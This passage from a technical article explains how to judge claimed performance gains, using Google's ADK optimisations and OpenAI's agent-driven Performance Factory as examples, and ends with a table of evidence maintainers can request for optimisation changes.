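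Both shipped changes are routine engineering. ADK used to copy a whole stored conversation and then discard the parts that a caller hadn't asked for. It now copies only the requested parts, using a faster method. It also used to load its audio, video and web server packages at startup, even for a simple text agent, and now loads them when a program needs them.

Google's summary of the post describes ADK as "40% faster in long sessions", which is broader than what the team measured. InfoQ's *Google Optimizes Agent Development Kit's 200K-line Python Codebase Overnight* (2026) specifies that the 40% is the reduction in the time ADK takes to prepare an in-memory session before it sends the first request to a model. The 21% is the reduction in the time a fresh program takes to load the package. These reductions correspond to speedups of about 1.67x and 1.27x on those two steps.

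A user may notice a much smaller gain. If preparing a long session took 100 milliseconds and the model then needed 3 seconds to answer, the whole step would fall from 3.10 seconds to 3.06, or by about 1.3%. A program that uses the audio and web packages still has to load them, only later. The gains are worth having in a framework that many programs share, particularly because they require little of its users.

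### Checking again after deployment

Even a careful review depends on benchmarks, and results in real use can differ. In November 2026, OpenAI described its Performance Factory, in which Codex agents find and fix slowdowns in ChatGPT. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Built a 'Performance Factory' Where Codex Agents Fix ChatGPT Slowdowns* that the work starts with an alert that the service has become slower or less available. An agent looks for the cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer reviews. After the fix goes live, another agent takes up the same task and checks whether performance has returned to its earlier level.

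The agents had investigated 1,700 cases and found 600 causes, or about 35%. That rate is weak evidence of how much speed remains in tuned code, because repairing a recent slowdown is a different job. If a page took 200 milliseconds until Tuesday and has taken 260 since, an engineer knows that 200 is possible and that something changed on Tuesday, and undoing that change may be enough. An engineer trying to speed up a program that has always taken 200 milliseconds has no such target and no particular change to suspect.

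The final check is still worth copying. A new optimisation has no earlier level to return to, so the submitter has to predict its effect before the change goes live. To test the prediction, it is better to run the old and new versions at the same time, each on a random share of the requests, than to compare last week with this week, because a quiet week can easily look like a 2% gain. If the predicted gain doesn't appear by an agreed date, the team can remove the new code rather than keep maintaining it.

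### A one-page review form

The more harm a mistake would do, the more evidence a maintainer should require. For a change that deletes a few lines of plainly repeated work, the maintainer needs little more than the two versions, their times and a comparison of their results. For several hundred new lines, or a claim to be the fastest program for a task, the maintainer should require the whole form.

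| The submitter supplies | What it rules out | Ask for more when |
|---|---|---|
| A profile from real use, showing the share of time spent in the changed code | Work on code that hardly matters | The claimed gain exceeds the ceiling from Amdahl's law |
| Exact versions, settings, hardware and the commands to repeat the test | A weak baseline, or a version timed against itself | The old version isn't the newest, or the reviewer can't repeat the test |
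| Raw times from fresh, alternating runs, with a confidence interval | Noise and lucky selection | The low end of the interval wouldn't justify the code |
| Times for each group of workloads and for a holdout, with every slowdown | Overfitting, or a gain on rare inputs only | Any group became slower, or one group supplies most of the gain |
| A comparison of old and new results on random and unusual inputs | Skipped work and changed answers | Any result differs, or the speedup is surprisingly large |
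| Memory use, accuracy and accepted inputs, before and after | A hidden trade | Any of them got worse |
| A performance test that fails on the old code | Losing the gain later without noticing | The time limit is far above the measured time |
| The class of gain and, for a new algorithm, a record of the literature search | Presenting a known idea as a discovery | A rival program or an older paper does the same job |
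| Each optimisation as a separate change, with its own gain and line count | Complexity that one good change carries in with it | A small part of the code gives most of the gain |
| Supported machines, and the name of whoever will maintain the code | Code that nobody can repair | The change adds threads, a cache or instructions for one processor |
| The expected effect in real use, and a date to check it | A gain that exists only in the benchmark | The effect hasn't appeared by that date |
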